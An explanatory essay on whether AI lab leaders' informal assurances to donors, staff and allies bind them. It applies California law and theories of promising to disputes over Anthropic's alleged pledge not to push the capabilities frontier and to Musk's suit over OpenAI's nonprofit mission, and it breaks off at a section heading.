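# Do AI lab leaders' informal assurances to donors, staff and allies bind them?

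## What would make an informal assurance binding?

An informal assurance is a statement about future conduct that someone makes in conversation, private messages or loose public remarks, outside any contract or formal policy. Leaders of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have given many such assurances. Some listeners later complained of broken promises, and the companies or their defenders replied that nobody had promised anything or that circumstances had changed. To judge these disputes, one needs to know what the leaders said and what makes an informal assurance binding.

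The disputes centre on three companies whose leaders all had reason to reassure people. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and needed donations and researchers who could have earned more elsewhere. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, drew much of its early support from effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities concerned with AI risk. Many of them feared that another lab would speed up an AI race. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, employed researchers who worried about what a large commercial owner might do with their work.

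### Five kinds of statement

Suppose the chief executive of an invented lab is talking to a donor about her company's next model. She might say any of the following:

- "We don't plan to release it." This reports a present intention. It is true or false on the day she says it, and she may change her mind the day after.
- "Our policy is not to release models like that." A policy guides the company until the company revises it, and everyone knows that companies revise policies.
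- "We won't release it unless a rival releases something stronger first." This is a commitment with an exception. The donor can hold her to it in every case but the one she named.
- "I promise you we won't release it." Now the donor has a claim to performance, and he can waive it if he likes.
- "Sign here: $2 million from you, no release for three years from us." This is a contract, and a court can enforce it.

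A commitment here means a statement that entitles the people who hear it to have it carried out. A statement of intention does not entitle them to that, and a policy entitles them at most to have the company follow it while it is in force. People disagree about whether Anthropic's leaders promised not to push the frontier, meaning not to release a model more capable than any other publicly available. Much of that disagreement is about whether the leaders made a commitment, stated an intention or described a policy.

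### What a court could enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California law is a sensible yardstick.

A contract needs terms definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. It also needs consideration, which means something given in exchange. Spoken contracts can be valid, but most informal assurances lack both definite terms and consideration. They set no time period and no measure for words like "best", and a donor ordinarily makes a gift rather than a purchase. A document signed later can also override earlier spoken assurances. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide* (2006), a recruit argued that spoken assurances protected him from dismissal without cause. The California Supreme Court ruled for the employer because he had signed a letter allowing it to dismiss him at any time.

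Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without a contract. According to Nakase Law Firm's *Promissory Estoppel in California*, the cases require a clear and unambiguous promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance by the person who received it, and injury as a result. Reliance includes holding back as well as acting. The rule that the California Supreme Court quoted in *C & K Engineering* (1978) covers "action or forbearance", so a critic who stayed silent because of a promise has relied on it. The doctrine developed partly around charities. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* describes a church that starts building a meetinghouse because parishioners have pledged money for it. The AI disputes reverse these roles, since the donors say they relied on the charity.

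Informal assurances usually fail the requirement that a promise be clear. In a foreclosure dispute that reached the California Court of Appeal (2015), a borrower said the bank had agreed by telephone to postpone a sale. The trial judge found "some negotiations" but nothing definite, and rejected the claim. Even a claimant who wins may recover less than they hoped for. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a builder that had been wrongly denied a public contract recover the cost of preparing its bid, but not its lost profits.

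Promissory fraud, by contrast, depends on the speaker's state of mind when she spoke. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996). Andrew Lazar ran his family's restaurant equipment company in New York. Rykoff-Sexton spent months recruiting him with talk of a secure job and quick raises in Los Angeles, and when he asked for a written contract, the company told him "our word is our bond". By his account, it was already planning a merger that would eliminate his position, and company policy capped raises at 2 to 3 percent. He moved his family in 1990 and lost the job in 1992.

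The court held that these allegations, which it had to assume were true at that early stage, amounted to fraud. A promise implies an intention to perform, so a promise made without that intention misstates a fact. Lazar had to show a misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false, intent to make him rely on it, justifiable reliance and damage, but not that the promise was enforceable as a contract. He also had to say who had spoken, with what authority, to whom, when, and in what words. Those details are hard to supply for a conversation at a party six years ago. Such claims sometimes succeed at trial. In *Helmer v. Bingham Toyota Isuzu* (2005), a California Court of Appeal case, a jury had awarded $450,913 in compensation, plus punitive damages, to a man who had left his previous job because of false promises.

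Fraud therefore covers a kind of statement that contract and estoppel do not. "We don't plan to release it" is not a promise, but a speaker who does plan to release it has lied about a fact, namely her current intention. Careful wording protects her if she later changes her mind, but does little if she already planned the release when she spoke.

Donors to a nonprofit may also be able to argue that their gifts created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for the charitable purpose for which it was given. All these claims have deadlines. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI because he had waited too long.

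### California's rule on misleading statements

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has added a duty of truthfulness specific to AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the statute's text, which bars a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain unsupervised crimes or loss of control. The ban exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

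The statute uses the word "statement" and does not limit it to writing, so the natural reading includes a podcast interview or a remark to a donor. There is some doubt, because another California law, Labor Code section 970, expressly covers spoken statements in its rule against false statements that lead people to move for a job (California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer, *Elements Needed to Prove Solicitation of Employee by Misrepresentation; CACI No. 2710*). A defence lawyer could argue that this statute would also mention speech if it were meant to cover it. She could also argue that a chief executive's private aside is not a statement by the company.

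SB 53 is of limited use to someone let down by an informal assurance. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and is capped at $1 million per violation. More importantly, the rule on statements only requires them to be truthful, so an honest and reasonable account of a company's plans does not become a violation when the plans change. Written safety frameworks are more binding, because a large developer that departs from its own framework faces the same penalty. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way with a model release, and OpenAI disputed the accusation, according to Fortune (2026). The difference gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague or to say nothing about them. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary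 on the forum LessWrong, worried that companies would find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all in interviews and posts.

### What morality adds

A moral obligation can arise even where no court would enforce it. The most useful account here is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's, in chapter 7 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He treats breaking a promise as one of several ways to wrong people by misleading them about what one will do.

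Scanlon's principle of fidelity, Principle F, is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). Suppose A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something unless B agrees otherwise. A knows that B wants to be assured of this, acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think she has succeeded. Both of them know all this, and each knows that the other knows it. Then A must do the thing, unless B releases her or she has some special justification. A doesn't have to use the word "promise", so "I never promised" is a weak defence if the other conditions are met. B doesn't have to have lost anything either. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, describes Scanlon's case of the guilty secret, in which a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without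 your promise, but he wanted the assurance, and you wrong him if you tell.

Two weaker principles cover expectations that fall short of this. The principle of due care forbids carelessly leading people to form reasonable but false expectations about one's conduct when they stand to lose significantly by relying on them. Under the principle of loss prevention, a speaker who has created an expectation about her conduct, on purpose or through negligence, must take reasonable steps to keep the other person from suffering a significant loss. She can do what the hearer expects, but a timely warning may be enough. If it is too late for a warning, she may have to compensate the hearer. Scanlon also has a counterpart to promissory fraud, which Lee reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*. It forbids getting someone to act by raising an expectation of a return that one has no intention of giving, when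 that person will foreseeably lose by it.

Critics say that Principle F is circular because the hearer's trust is supposed to create the obligation, but the hearer's reason to trust is that the speaker is obliged. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) defends Scanlon on that point, but argues that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. In Scanlon's own example, the profligate pal has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If obligation rests on expectation, he seems to owe nothing, and the theory would wrongly leave a company leader with a bad record freer to break an assurance than one with a good record.

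David Owens, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, avoids the problem by basing promises on authority. On his account, people often want the right to decide what someone else will do, not just to predict it, and a promise gives them that right. A sceptical donor who extracts a promise therefore holds the right even if he doesn't believe the promise will be kept. The two accounts still agree that "we don't plan to" is not a promise, because a leader who says it neither tells the donor that his consent is needed nor gives him the decision.

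### Reputation

David Hume thought that self-interest was "the first obligation to the performance of promises" and that moral feeling came later. When a person breaks her word, others stop dealing with her. If an AI company breaks its word, a donor might give elsewhere, a recruit might decline an offer, or an ally might start to criticise it in public.

Reputation can bind a leader without a judge or a theory of promising, but only if people learn what the leader said and can still withhold something the leader wants. A private assurance often leaves no record that a third party can check, and a lab that has raised billions from investors may no longer care much about the donors who paid for its first year. Reputational harm is also poorly targeted, since it can fall on a leader who only reported a plan and miss one who broke a clear promise in private.

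### When circumstances change

Whether "things changed" is a good defence depends on what the speaker said. If she only reported an intention, she needs no excuse for changing course, though she may still owe a warning. If she made a commitment with exceptions, the first question is whether the new facts fall under an exception she named. If she made a promise without exceptions, she needs either a release from it or a justification strong enough to override it.

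Thomas Hobbes offered a good test for that justification. He held that people may back out of an agreement for fear that the other side will default only if the fear comes from something that arose after they agreed, because what did not stop them from promising should not excuse them from performing. Similarly, contract law may excuse a party when an unforeseen event makes performance impossible or extremely burdensome, but seldom because performance has become unprofitable. By this standard, fierce competition and the cost of computing power are weak excuses for a lab leader if both were plain to see when she gave the assurance. A war or a new law that came afterward would be a better one.

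Even a good excuse rarely ends the speaker's duties. If she can still reach the hearer, she can ask to be released. If he can still change course, she should tell him in time. If his money is already gone, an apology and some compensation may be all she can offer.

### The chief executive and the donor

Over dinner in March, the chief executive of the invented lab tells the donor, "we don't plan to release the best model". The donor gives $2 million in April. The following February, the lab releases the most capable model on the market.

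Suppose first that she meant what she said and that he would have given the money anyway. He has no contract, no clear promise for estoppel and no lie to sue over. Principle F doesn't apply, since she never suggested that she needed his consent to change the plan, and he has lost nothing by relying on her. He may still feel misled and tell his friends, and they may stop giving. Her sentence also covered little. The company could have built such a model and kept it in-house without contradicting her, and "the best model" might have meant the best in the world or only the company's best.

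Now suppose he chose her lab over another charity because of that sentence, and she knew it. Estoppel probably still fails, because "don't plan to" is not a clear promise, but her moral position is worse. If the plan changes in September, loss prevention requires her to call him. If she also offers to return whatever the lab hasn't spent, she has probably done enough. But if he first hears of the change from the press release in February, she has wronged him, even though she broke no promise. If he had instead relied on her by shelving a critical essay, the September call would restore most of what he lost, since he could then publish it, though a court would struggle to value the months of silence in money.

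Different wording changes more. The donor says he will give only if he can count on it, and she answers, "You can count on it. We won't release anything stronger than what's already public." She has now met the conditions of Principle F, and on Owens's account the decision is his, even if he privately doubts her. A phone call in September is no longer enough; she has to ask him to release her. He also has a reasonable estoppel claim, though a court is more likely to order his money returned than the model withdrawn. He might even have a contract, since he gave the money in return for her word, but her lawyers would point out that she set no end date and no measure of "stronger".

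If a rival releases a better model in January, she can release one that only matches it and still keep her word. Her investors' growing impatience for revenue wouldn't justify a release in the same way, because she could have foreseen it in March.

In the last variation, she again says only "we don't plan to", but the February release is already on the company's internal schedule. That wording protected her when she was sincere, but here it is a false statement of fact, and the donor may have a fraud claim if he gave because of it. If she presented the plan as a precaution against catastrophic risk, and her company is large enough, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty under SB 53, though none of it would go to the donor. Calling him in September would limit his losses, but her statement in March would still have been false. To win a fraud claim, he would still have to prove what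 she said over dinner and what she knew.

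## Did Anthropic's leaders promise not to push the capabilities frontier?

Anthropic's leaders probably didn't promise this explicitly. Several people came away from conversations with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believing that the company would not release a model more capable than its rivals' public ones. In March 2024 it released a model that it described as better than theirs. Nobody has published a recording, email or note that contains a promise. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that Anthropic planned for a time to hold back and, when the plan changed, didn't tell the people who were counting on it.

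Some of the evidence comes from people describing their own conversations or experience, and some from people repeating what others said or heard. The rest is Anthropic's text or Amodei's on-the-record remarks, most of it public.

### Before Claude 3

The earliest statement comes from a public Future of Life Institute podcast in early 2022. Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations' models, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He was giving his view of what the company ought to do, and he didn't mention a rule about releases in that passage.

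The most detailed first-hand account comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who discussed Anthropic's scaling policy with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that the company would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but give the public access only to second-best ones, catching up if another lab released something stronger. That way, it would stay relevant without feeding a race. This is close to the invented chief executive's commitment, which had the exception "unless a rival releases something stronger first". But Gwern published his account well over a year after the conversation, and he reported an impression, not Amodei's words.

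OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after that conversation. The following March, Anthropic published the text that critics quote most often, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in which it wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". In context, this statement explains why Anthropic generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, and isn't about releasing models.

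In the next few sentences, which are more relevant, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was "smaller". So the company had held back a strong model, as Gwern's account would predict. But "smaller" doesn't mean closed, and the passage describes a decision about one model, not a rule for later ones. In the same post, Anthropic said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" tied to safety standards soon, so it presumably didn't think the sentence about its publishing habits was already such a commitment.

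But in a pitch deck for investors that leaked in 2023, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Some critics concluded that Amodei had told investors one thing and safety-minded allies another.

Gwern saw no contradiction, because a lab can train the best model without releasing it. He argued that two leading labs could hold back improvements, and that if a newcomer spent $10 billion to compete, one of them would cut prices or release a better model. Critics doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to sell the best product. Gwern's reading is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with a pitch meant to attract investors.

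Later in 2023, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter. Once "the ecosystem had changed", he said, the company "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". This is the nearest thing to a public notice that the plan had changed, but someone who expected Anthropic to release only second-best models could have heard it without realising that the company might now release the best one.

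In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties model development to safety measures. The RSP set no limit on releasing a model stronger than everyone else's. It also barred the company from justifying a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous rival model, whereas under the rule Gwern described, a rival's release would free Anthropic to act. One critic later reported reading the policy and the rule together, taking the RSP to govern how Anthropic would scale while it stayed at or behind the frontier. The RSP's wording did not rule out that reading.

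### After the launch

The argument began within days of Claude 3's release in March 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's earliest investors, wrote that he had understood there was a commitment. His statement is no longer online, but according to people who discussed it at the time, he believed that Anthropic had committed verbally not to "meaningfully advance" the frontier. Moskovitz was a first-hand witness, but we have his account only second-hand. It is also unclear whether the conversation took place before or after he invested, or before or after the RSP.

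Gwern came forward because Moskovitz had, and he said he shared "the same impression everyone else seems to have". His account therefore supports Moskovitz's less than an independent one would. Gwern added that Anthropic's conduct had fitted the policy until then, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave first-hand evidence against such a promise. He had tried to understand the company's strategy before he joined, and he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He remembered a "more amorphous" idea that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. By 2024, he said, the explicit limits were those in the RSP. Hubinger had an employer to defend, but he was also the sort of safety-minded recruit the assurance would have been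 meant to attract. His account shows that not everyone got the same impression, but Gwern may still have remembered correctly, because Amodei may have spoken differently to different people.

Other staff gave more mixed answers. At a social gathering around 2024, a LessWrong commenter asked several Anthropic employees about Moskovitz's belief. By the commenter's second-hand account, some said Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment, though holding back might have been among their "de facto strategic priorities at the time". A critic of the company wrote that unnamed employees had privately agreed that Anthropic implied it would hold back.

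The firmest denial is also second-hand. Someone asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. By that person's account, the company said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, reported that Nishad Singh had the same impression as Moskovitz. Singh was an executive at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that invested in Anthropic and collapsed in late 2022. Samin also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to prospective employees and philanthropic investors. His report is second-hand and doesn't quote what Singh heard, so it makes it more likely that Singh and Moskovitz shared an impression but doesn't show what caused it.

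### Did Claude 3 push the frontier?

By its own account, Anthropic did push the capabilities frontier. The company said at launch that Claude 3 outperformed its peers, and it answered the enquirer just as plainly. Even a narrow lead would count as pushing the frontier.

Any lead Claude 3 had was narrow. One defender pointed out that it did little better than the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks, apart from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3 did worse than a GPT-4 version that OpenAI had released in November 2023. Critics replied that Anthropic had either exaggerated in its launch post or pushed the frontier, and that both were bad.

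If Amodei told Moskovitz that Anthropic wouldn't "meaningfully" advance the frontier, a small lead over a year-old model was arguably consistent with that. But if he told Gwern that Anthropic would release only second-best models, the company broke that assurance by taking even a small lead.

Later models made the distinction less important. Samin wrote in 2025 that new Anthropic releases routinely pushed the frontier, and Zarkesh argued in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company had significantly accelerated the AI race by doing so. Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the summer of 2026, described a strategy that shifted from staying near the frontier without accelerating it to pushing progress forward as desirable. Zarkesh's account of the years before 2024 is second-hand, but it matches what the employees at the gathering reportedly said.

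### Six explanations

The LessWrong commenter who had questioned the employees set out six explanations:

- Moskovitz and Gwern heard a firmer commitment than Amodei meant, and a reasonable bystander would mostly blame them.
- Amodei explained himself badly, perhaps understandably, but in a way that was bound to confuse people.
- He changed his mind, which makes this more like a broken commitment and the later denials more like lies.
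- He chose vague words on purpose, to reassure an important backer without committing the company.
- He lied to both of them.
- He was lying to himself, or confusing himself.

Mishearing alone doesn't easily explain Gwern's account. People often misjudge how firmly someone means a statement, but they seldom invent a two-part rule about which models a company will build and which it will release. Some employees also remembered a priority of this kind from the time, which suggests that Anthropic's leaders did say something like it.

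The claim that Amodei deliberately lied is also hard to support. It requires that he intended something other than what he said in October 2022, when Anthropic was holding Claude back. The pitch deck is the best evidence for a lie, but it leaked after ChatGPT had changed the market, and the sentence that critics quote is about training.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether Amodei's wording was clumsy or deliberately vague. Either would leave listeners confused and benefit Anthropic, with no promise on record. His private messages from 2022 might show which it was. Self-deception would be even harder to test. The commenter thought these distinctions mattered little in practice, since people should discount Amodei's reassurances in any of these cases. But a fraud claim would depend on whether he was clumsy or dishonest.

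Amodei may have sincerely described a plan that his listeners took for a commitment, and the company may then have changed the plan. This explanation fits best, but the list leaves it out. One participant in the 2024 argument, working from public information, dated the change to late 2022 or early 2023, around the time of ChatGPT. If so, Amodei broke no promise, but under Scanlon's principle of loss prevention he owed a warning to anyone who stood to lose by relying on the old plan.

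Gwern is the clearest example of someone who changed his behaviour. When another commenter asked whether he would keep sharing ideas with Anthropic, as he reportedly did, he answered that he would "probably pause such things for a while". He also concluded that he should have read the RSP more carefully. A court would have little basis for applying promissory estoppel, which requires a clear promise, because neither he nor Moskovitz has published one in Amodei's words.

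### Were the listeners at fault?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, argued that people often fail to distinguish between current intentions, commitments that extreme events might override, and solemn vows. He said rationalists in particular hear vows when other people mean intentions. He suggested that whenever an outsider makes a claim about the future, they imagine the speaker first admitting that they don't really believe in plans and are making everything up along the way. He said critics had built a case on one offhand line about what Anthropic did "not wish" to do, and that if they had formed strong expectations from so little, they were responsible for that.

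Ngo has disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth is in OpenAI shares. That gives him no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, a competitor, though a lenient standard for loose assurances would benefit both companies.

He is right about the "wish" line. But his argument is uncomfortable for Anthropic's early supporters, as he pointed out, because they would have had to say that Anthropic deserved their money and labour because its leaders currently had "a feeling" that it would be good not to push the frontier. He thought people would have acted differently if that had been the only argument.

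His critics replied that this was the problem. Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people, and both had reached the same understanding after talking to Amodei. Others had picked it up from Anthropic staff over several years. The error, if it was one, always favoured the company, since safety-minded engineers would rather join a lab that isn't racing. The belief had even spread to OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, then a director, co-wrote a paper that contrasted Anthropic's restraint with OpenAI's conduct. Someone at Anthropic very likely noticed that people believed this.

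The critics asked only for an explanation from Anthropic. It could have said that it had never meant to make a binding commitment and apologized for the confusion, or that it had meant to hold back and explained why it had stopped. Ngo thought such a statement would have been nice, but he didn't blame the company for staying silent when people treated everything it published with hostility. He partly conceded after hearing that employees had confirmed the implication, but noted that an implication is still much weaker than a commitment.

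The critics have the better case on whether Anthropic had a duty to correct the misunderstanding. Ngo's argument explains how it could have begun innocently, but not why Anthropic left it uncorrected after March 2024, when a major investor had described it in public and a short post would have cleared it up.

### What changed

Amodei has come closest to publicly defending the shift in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is almost the reverse of what Gwern had understood in 2022. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that comment better, but said its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards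 by showing that a lab can build AI responsibly. He wrote that he had "learned repeatedly" that the forces behind this strategy are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

This is only indirect evidence, because Amodei was answering Calvin's list and not the old complaint about the frontier. A lesson from experience is a good reason to change a plan but would be a weaker excuse for breaking a promise. By Hobbes's standard, a new fact counts only if the speaker couldn't have weighed it at the time, and the pull of competition was hardly new to people who had left OpenAI to start a rival. ChatGPT's success was a bigger surprise, and Amodei could fairly say that holding back made less difference once a race was under way.

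Anthropic handled a written pledge differently. In February 2026 it published a third version of the RSP, which dropped the company's pledge to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) places the change in 2025 and reports that co-founder Jared Kaplan said stopping training would do no good. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, acknowledged pushing for the change. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Dario Amodei defended the new version in his reply to Calvin as necessary for flexibility.

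Many people disliked the revision, and publishing a change isn't the same as getting permission for it. But everyone could see what Anthropic had pledged, what it had removed and who was defending the removal. Even when Samin accused the company of quietly weakening earlier versions of the RSP, he could make his case by comparing the texts, which nobody can do with a conversation from October 2022.

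### How allies lost trust

Anthropic was the second AI lab to disappoint many effective altruists, after OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Anthropic was supposed to be different. Moskovitz helped get it started and sat in on its board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

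In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars when the company went public on November 19, 2026. Moskovitz told the Times that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. He didn't accuse Amodei of breaking a promise, and his statement doesn't show that a particular assurance persuaded him to invest.

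More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that some prominent safety advocates had come to see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and was still trying to make companies compete on safety.

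The frontier assurance explains only part of this. Samin's complaints also covered lobbying and non-disparagement agreements, and much of the alarm in 2026 was about the speed of the whole industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior Anthropic researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026).

Zarkesh lost confidence in Anthropic but did not conclude that its leaders were dishonest. The letter calls the company's founding premise sincere and describes Amodei as driven by "immense care for the world". It argues that people who believe their own lab is the most responsible will find an altruistic reason for almost anything that keeps it ahead. If that is right, Amodei could have meant what he said in 2022 and still have been unreliable, because the same belief that made him want to hold back would later give him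 a reason to push ahead.

Others still back the company, and some have gone to work there. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move to help design Claude's character, two and a half years after the *Core views* post and well after the argument over Claude 3. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers the strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

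Mowshowitz calls Anthropic frustrating and its safety culture still inadequate, but he credits it with decisions that cost it money. The company filters biological queries aggressively, delayed its Mythos model and refuses to sell to companies based in China. Zarkesh adds that it brought in outside evaluators and put off its next large training run. Supporters who argue this way judge Anthropic by what it has given up, so they can trust it without settling what Amodei told anyone in 2022.

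## Could donors or recruits hold OpenAI to its nonprofit mission?

No donor or recruit has yet held OpenAI to its nonprofit mission in court. Elon Musk, OpenAI's best-known donor, sued over its turn toward profit and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long. No court decided whether the assurances he received bound the company. A recruit would probably have a harder case. Two state attorneys general got OpenAI to accept enforceable terms without having to prove that anyone had promised them anything.

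### What Musk heard and what he gave

In June 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk a plan for a nonprofit AI lab that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." They founded OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Its certificate of incorporation stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the emails that Musk relied on and noted that no contract or gift document set any terms.

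The most important assurances came two years later, after the founders had concluded by 2017 that they needed more money than donors could give and were discussing a for-profit company. On September 20 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for someone else's startup. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word that he too would like to continue with it, and in January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out these exchanges in her January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

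Altman's and Brockman's replies to Musk come close to meeting Scanlon's Principle F. Musk had made his funding conditional on a commitment, and both men answered in a way that would reassure him, even though Altman literally reported only a feeling and Brockman only a wish. It is less clear what they would have been promising. "A firm commitment to stay" might only mean that the founders wouldn't leave. Nobody said how long OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, or whether a nonprofit could own a for-profit company.

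Reports of Musk's donations range from $38 million to $44 million, and the lower figure is more reliable. Gonzalez Rogers wrote "$44+ million" in March 2025, early in the case, but about $38 million in 2026, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. The total included payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent between 2016 and 2020. Just under $10 million came after Musk left the board in February 2018. He had given most of the money before Altman sent that reply, so he can't have given it because of the reply.

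### OpenAI's answer

In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions. Its tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts. Musk had sent the money through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to advise on where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore not legally donated to it, so he could neither attach conditions nor sue.

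OpenAI also had evidence that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit structure. He had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. When the news came out, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he, Musk, had no financial interest in the new company. In February 2025, while his lawsuit was under way, Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers.

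This evidence weakens Musk's case but doesn't settle it. Someone who proposes one for-profit arrangement hasn't consented to every other one, and someone who was promised something can choose the terms on which he gives up that promise. Still, it is hard to believe that Musk gave his money on the condition that OpenAI never seek a profit. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control of the company and stopped paying when they refused.

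OpenAI's need for capital is a reasonable excuse for going back on the 2015 assurances, because the founders seem not to have understood how much the work would cost when they began. It is a poor excuse for going back on later ones, because OpenAI itself says the need was clear by 2017. Under Hobbes's test, it therefore can't excuse going back on something Altman or Brockman told Musk that autumn.

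### From a founding agreement to a charitable trust

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and dropped that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. In August he filed a federal suit that grew to 26 claims and centred on an alleged founding agreement.

Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, rejected Musk's argument that emails written between 2015 and 2019 formed an express contract, but let him argue that the parties' conduct implied one. She also dismissed a false-advertising claim about OpenAI's launch statement, partly because Musk had helped write it. In October 2025 Musk had to choose between the implied-contract claim and one for unjust enrichment, and he chose unjust enrichment. Reuters reported that he also dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, saying this would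 streamline the case.

Two claims were left. To establish a charitable trust, Musk had to show that he intended to create one, that he gave property to it and that it had a charitable purpose. The purpose was the difficult part, because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, while a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, does. Musk testified that he had given his money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. For unjust enrichment, he had to show that OpenAI had received a benefit from him and that keeping it would be unjust.

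Neither claim requires a clear promise by Altman. A donor sets the terms of a charitable trust, and what the charity told him is evidence of how both sides understood those terms. Informal assurances can therefore help a donor more here than under promissory estoppel, where a claim based on a vague promise usually fails.

A donor must also have the right to sue. California once let only its attorney general enforce charitable trusts. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court allowed people with a special interest in a trust to sue as well, and in 2005 an appeal court let a foundation sue over a professorship it had paid for at UCLA. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as a donor even though his money had passed through intermediaries. Other courts don't have to follow her, but if they did, the many large donors who give through intermediaries would benefit.

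### What the judge said about the assurances

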